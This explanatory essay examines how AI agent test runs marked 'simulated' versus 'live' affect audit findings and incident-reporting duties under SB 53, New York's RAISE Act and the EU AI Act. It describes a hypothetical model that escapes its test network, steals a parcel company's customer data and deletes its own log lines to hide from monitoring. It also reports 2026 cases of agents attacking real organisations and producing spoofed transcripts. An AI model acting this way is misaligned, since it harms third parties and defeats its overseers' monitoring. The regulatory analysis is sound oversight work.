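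### The warning on hypothetical trading results

Rule 4.41 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires people who run commodity funds or advise on futures trading to attach a warning to any simulated or hypothetical performance they present, so that readers don't mistake it for real results. The warning must use wording prescribed by either the Commission or a registered futures association. In written material, it must appear prominently and right beside the results.

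The Commission's text warns that simulated results do not represent actual trading and that, because nobody executed the trades, the figures may over- or under-compensate for market factors such as a lack of liquidity. People also design simulated trading programs with the benefit of hindsight. The text ends by disclaiming any suggestion that an account is likely to make similar profits or losses.

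Both problems have close counterparts in tests of agents. Developers who simulate a refund may assume that the payment service never times out, much as those who simulate a trade may assume that a buyer is always available at the listed price. Developers introduce hindsight when they adjust an agent until it passes a set of cases and then report its score on the same cases. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by testing on cases separate from the failures they train on.

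The placement requirement is the most worth copying, because people often quote a figure without the page of limitations at the back. The fixed wording is less useful because it is the same for careful and careless simulations, and readers soon learn to skip it. An auditor can do better by stating the specific limits of the runs being reported.

### Wording an audit finding

Suppose an auditor had to report on the shop's 9,000 simulated runs before the agent went live. "The agent complies with the refund policy in 99.9% of cases" would be a poor finding, because "cases" could mean real customers. Adding "in testing" would do little to rule that out, since Anthropic's models attacked real companies in testing.

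The finding should have the word "simulated" in the same sentence as the rate, so that anyone who copies the sentence also copies the label. It should name what was a stand-in and how someone established that, and give the count and the denominator. If nobody has compared the simulation with live service, the finding should admit it and make no estimate of the live rate. For the shop, it could read:

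> In 9,000 simulated runs between September 1 and 30, 2026, version 3 of the refund agent broke the refund policy 9 times (0.10%; 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.19%). It resolved 8,100 requests and passed the other 900 to staff. The payment service was an imitation, a language model played the customers, and the refund limit was in enforcing mode. A key and path check before each run found no live payment key and no route to a live system. The result applies to this version of the agent, with these instructions and the 300 test cases in the annex, which developers did not use to adjust the agent. Nobody has compared this simulation with live service, and the confidence interval reflects chance variation between simulated runs, not how often the agent will break the policy with real customers. The shop should begin with a supervised pilot in which a person approves every refund, and it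 should report violations in the pilot separately from those in the simulated runs.

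## Legal duties that depend on whether a run was a test

Suppose a developer in San Francisco gives an unreleased model a hacking exercise on a network that is meant to be isolated, but someone has left a connection open. The model breaks into a real parcel company in Lyon and copies 10,000 customers' addresses. It then deletes lines from its own activity log so that the developer's monitoring software misses the intrusion. Nobody is hurt, and the run is recorded as "simulated".

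In California, and soon in New York, a developer's duty to report an incident depends partly on what behavior the test was designed to elicit. In the European Union, it depends on whether the model was already on the market, where the test took place and how serious the harm was. An auditor can't reliably determine any of these facts from a record marked only "simulated".

### California's exception for evaluations

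California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident. One is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft in Lyon fits none of these three.

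The remaining kind requires no injury, but it has three conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
3. The way it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only this kind of incident has an exception for evaluations. If a test killed someone through loss of control of the model, the developer would have to report it. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but that evaluation tested hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security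 Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also read the exception as limited to deception tests and consider the second condition arguably met in that case.

Their reading fits the words better, although a developer could argue that "this behavior" includes any attempt to get around security controls, which a hacking test does invite. The word "context" is also open to dispute, because a run that escapes its test network may or may not still be in the context of the evaluation.

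The clause turns on the purpose of the test and never mentions the environment. The two are easy to confuse because most evaluations are simulations, but they can vary separately:

| Actual environment | Test designed to elicit deception of the developer | Run with any other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Exception applies | No exception |
| Live | Unsettled if the run has left the test network | No exception |

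On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the Lyon run belongs in the bottom right cell. A compliance officer who assumed that "simulated" meant "exempt" would wrongly close the file. Correcting the label to "live" would prevent that mistake, but she would still need the test plan to learn the test's purpose.

The label also affects the third condition. Breaking into a working company shows more about what a model can do than breaking into an imitation with a planted weakness, so falsely labeling a run "simulated" makes it look less dangerous than it was. Even so, Arnold and Llerena think this condition would be the hardest to meet in the Hugging Face case, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. The condition is hard to meet in the Lyon run for the same reason, so the developer may well owe California no report even if its record of the run is perfect.

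A wrong label can delay a required report. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover that its January run had been live.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer had told the public that its dangerous tests all ran on isolated networks, a path test for each run would help show that the developer had reasonable grounds for the statement, much more than a label copied from a settings file would.

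### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amending bill, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and makes the same exception for evaluations, but its deadline and the deadline's starting point differ. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has.

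That second trigger makes a wrong label less useful as an excuse. If an engineer sees a real company's customer records in the transcript, the developer may already have learned enough to start the clock, even though the run is still labeled "simulated". In California, the developer could more easily argue that it had discovered nothing until somebody investigated. Neither clock would start while the transcript was unread.

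According to Arnold and Llerena, Illinois SB 315 defines a critical safety incident the same way. It also requires audits. An audit could find a run that the developer never reported because it never noticed the open connection, but only if the auditor examined the runs and networks directly. An auditor who checked only whether the developer followed its written procedures could approve the Lyon record, since someone may have filled it in exactly as instructed.

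SB 53 does not require audits. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that outsiders could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour as early as May.

### The EU's exclusion for testing

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Other Union law still applies to such work, and "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

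Article 3 defines that phrase more narrowly than it sounds, as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Lyon run left the simulated environment when the model reached the parcel company, but nobody was trying to gather data there or check whether the system complied with the Act.

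An accidental live run may therefore fall between the two categories. Read literally, the definition favours the developer, because such a run is not "testing in real world conditions" and the exclusion still covers it. A regulator could reply that the purpose of the exclusion is to cover work that stays in the laboratory, and that a developer should not benefit from failing to keep it there. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns more generally that the line between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred.

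The exclusion also depends on when a model counts as in service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a case for applying the Act once a developer deploys a system internally. If the San Francisco developer's staff in Europe had been using the model to write code, the model might have lost the exclusion before the exercise began. An audit record would need the date of that first use as well as the environment of the run.

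#### Planned tests on real people

The rules are clearer when a company intends a test to be live. Suppose a recruitment firm is developing an agent that ranks job applicants, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. If the firm tries the agent on invented applicants before release, Article 2(8) excludes the test from the Act. If it uses real applicants for real vacancies, it must meet the conditions in Article 60.

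The firm must submit a written testing plan to the market surveillance authority where the test will take place, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. The authority has to approve the plan, and the applicants generally have to give informed consent. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. A test normally lasts no more than six months and can be extended once for the same length.

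If the firm labelled this run "simulated" because the agent was not yet on sale, it could miss all of these conditions. Under Article 3, a real-world test that meets the conditions doesn't count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. If the test doesn't meet them, the firm loses that protection, and an authority could argue that it had put the agent into service.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products covered by a further group of EU safety laws, such as those for cars and aircraft.

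The label "AI Act sandbox" doesn't show whether a run was simulated, because Article 57 of the Act allows supervised real-world testing inside a regulatory sandbox. A run with that label could involve real applicants who miss out on jobs.

#### Incident reports and logs

The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Article 60 extends this duty to serious incidents during real-world tests. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

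Under EU law, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attack on an invented parcel company with invented customers has none of these effects. The real theft might qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, because the model took personal data. Whether a run was sandboxed or live therefore matters more under EU law than under SB 53, since it can determine whether there was an incident at all.

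It is unclear how Article 55 applies to the Lyon run, for two reasons. The definition refers to an incident involving an AI "system", while Article 55 binds providers of "models". Article 55 also may not apply to the unreleased model if Article 2(8) excludes the whole test. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on which models were involved. OpenAI described only one of the models it named as pre-release, and an incident involving only unreleased models would fit the exclusion better.

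Some of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies; the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
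| Automatic logs, Article 12, kept for at least six months under Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Serious-incident reports, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |

### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that help governments classify events consistently but create no reporting duty. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

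The theft in Lyon is an incident if it violated the customers' data-protection rights, which it probably did. The definition of an incident includes development, so it doesn't matter that the run was a test or that it was labelled simulated in the record.

The same attack in a properly isolated simulation would not be an incident, because nobody would be harmed. It would be a hazard if it showed the model could plausibly do the same to a real company. Many simulated failures would not meet that standard. For example, if the simulated company had published its password on its home page, the attack would reveal little about companies that keep theirs private. A database would overstate the harm AI has caused if it counted every simulated attack as an incident, but it would lose early warnings if it left them all out.

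### Official action on the 2026 cases

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of California's emergency office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The quotation doesn't show which condition the attack failed to meet, so it doesn't settle how the office reads the exception for evaluations. Snow also spoke before the investigators' report of August 26, which described spoofed transcripts. The transcripts are better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had in July, but they do little to prove that catastrophic risk materially increased.

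OpenAI has since asked California to change the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, 2026). This would cover the Lyon run without proof of deception. The word "could" might also bring in attacks on simulated companies, so lawmakers would need to decide whether a simulated company counts as a third party. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needs to ensure.

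The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on older and more general law. On November 16 he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The run being a test is no obvious defence, because the complaint is about how OpenAI tested. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. He also wants a court to order secure testing environments and monitoring. The complaint's claims are allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

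Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the European Commission on their July disclosures before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 29 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. A request is a preliminary step and does not imply a finding against the recipient.

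OpenAI has not reported incidents to Brussels consistently. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about agents that took over a German developers' wiki (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026). But a spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. A company may also report out of caution, so the wiki report doesn't show that the law required one.

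In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) cites Euronews in reporting that the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by October, and notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A decision could settle whether an accidental live run is still covered by the exclusion for testing.

### Whether a record must name the environment

None of these laws expressly requires an audit record to state whether a run was simulated or live. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the same four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The last item is the closest to such a requirement, but internal use can be simulated or live. The reasons may imply that the run was live if the developer cites harm to real people.

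Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events relevant to risks and monitoring. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, and that list does not include whether the system was running in a test or live environment. Annex IX requires firms to register each planned real-world test under a Union-wide identification number, but they do not have to copy that number into the agent's log, where it would identify the run as a test.

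A developer could add the missing facts to the run's record itself. For the Lyon run, the additions might look like this:

```
{"entry": 1, "written": "2026-11-02T08:00:00Z", "run": "r-311", "type": "run_start",
  "designed_to_elicit":   ["intrusion into assigned targets", "test plan"],
  "model_status":         ["not on EU market; no internal use", "release manager"],
  "eu_test_registration": ["none", "legal team"],
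  "intended_environment": ["simulated", "test plan"],
  "actual_environment":   ["unknown", "launcher"]}

{"entry": 2, "written": "2026-11-09T15:20:00Z", "run": "r-311", "type": "correction",
  "corrects": 1, "applies_from": "2026-11-02T13:47:00Z",
  "actual_environment":   ["live", "egress log"],
  "facts_learned":        ["2026-11-09T14:05:00Z", "security engineer"]}
```

The `facts_learned` time would help show when a reporting deadline began. The developer should finalize the `designed_to_elicit` field before the run starts, because after an incident it has a reason to describe the test's purpose broadly enough to fit the exception.
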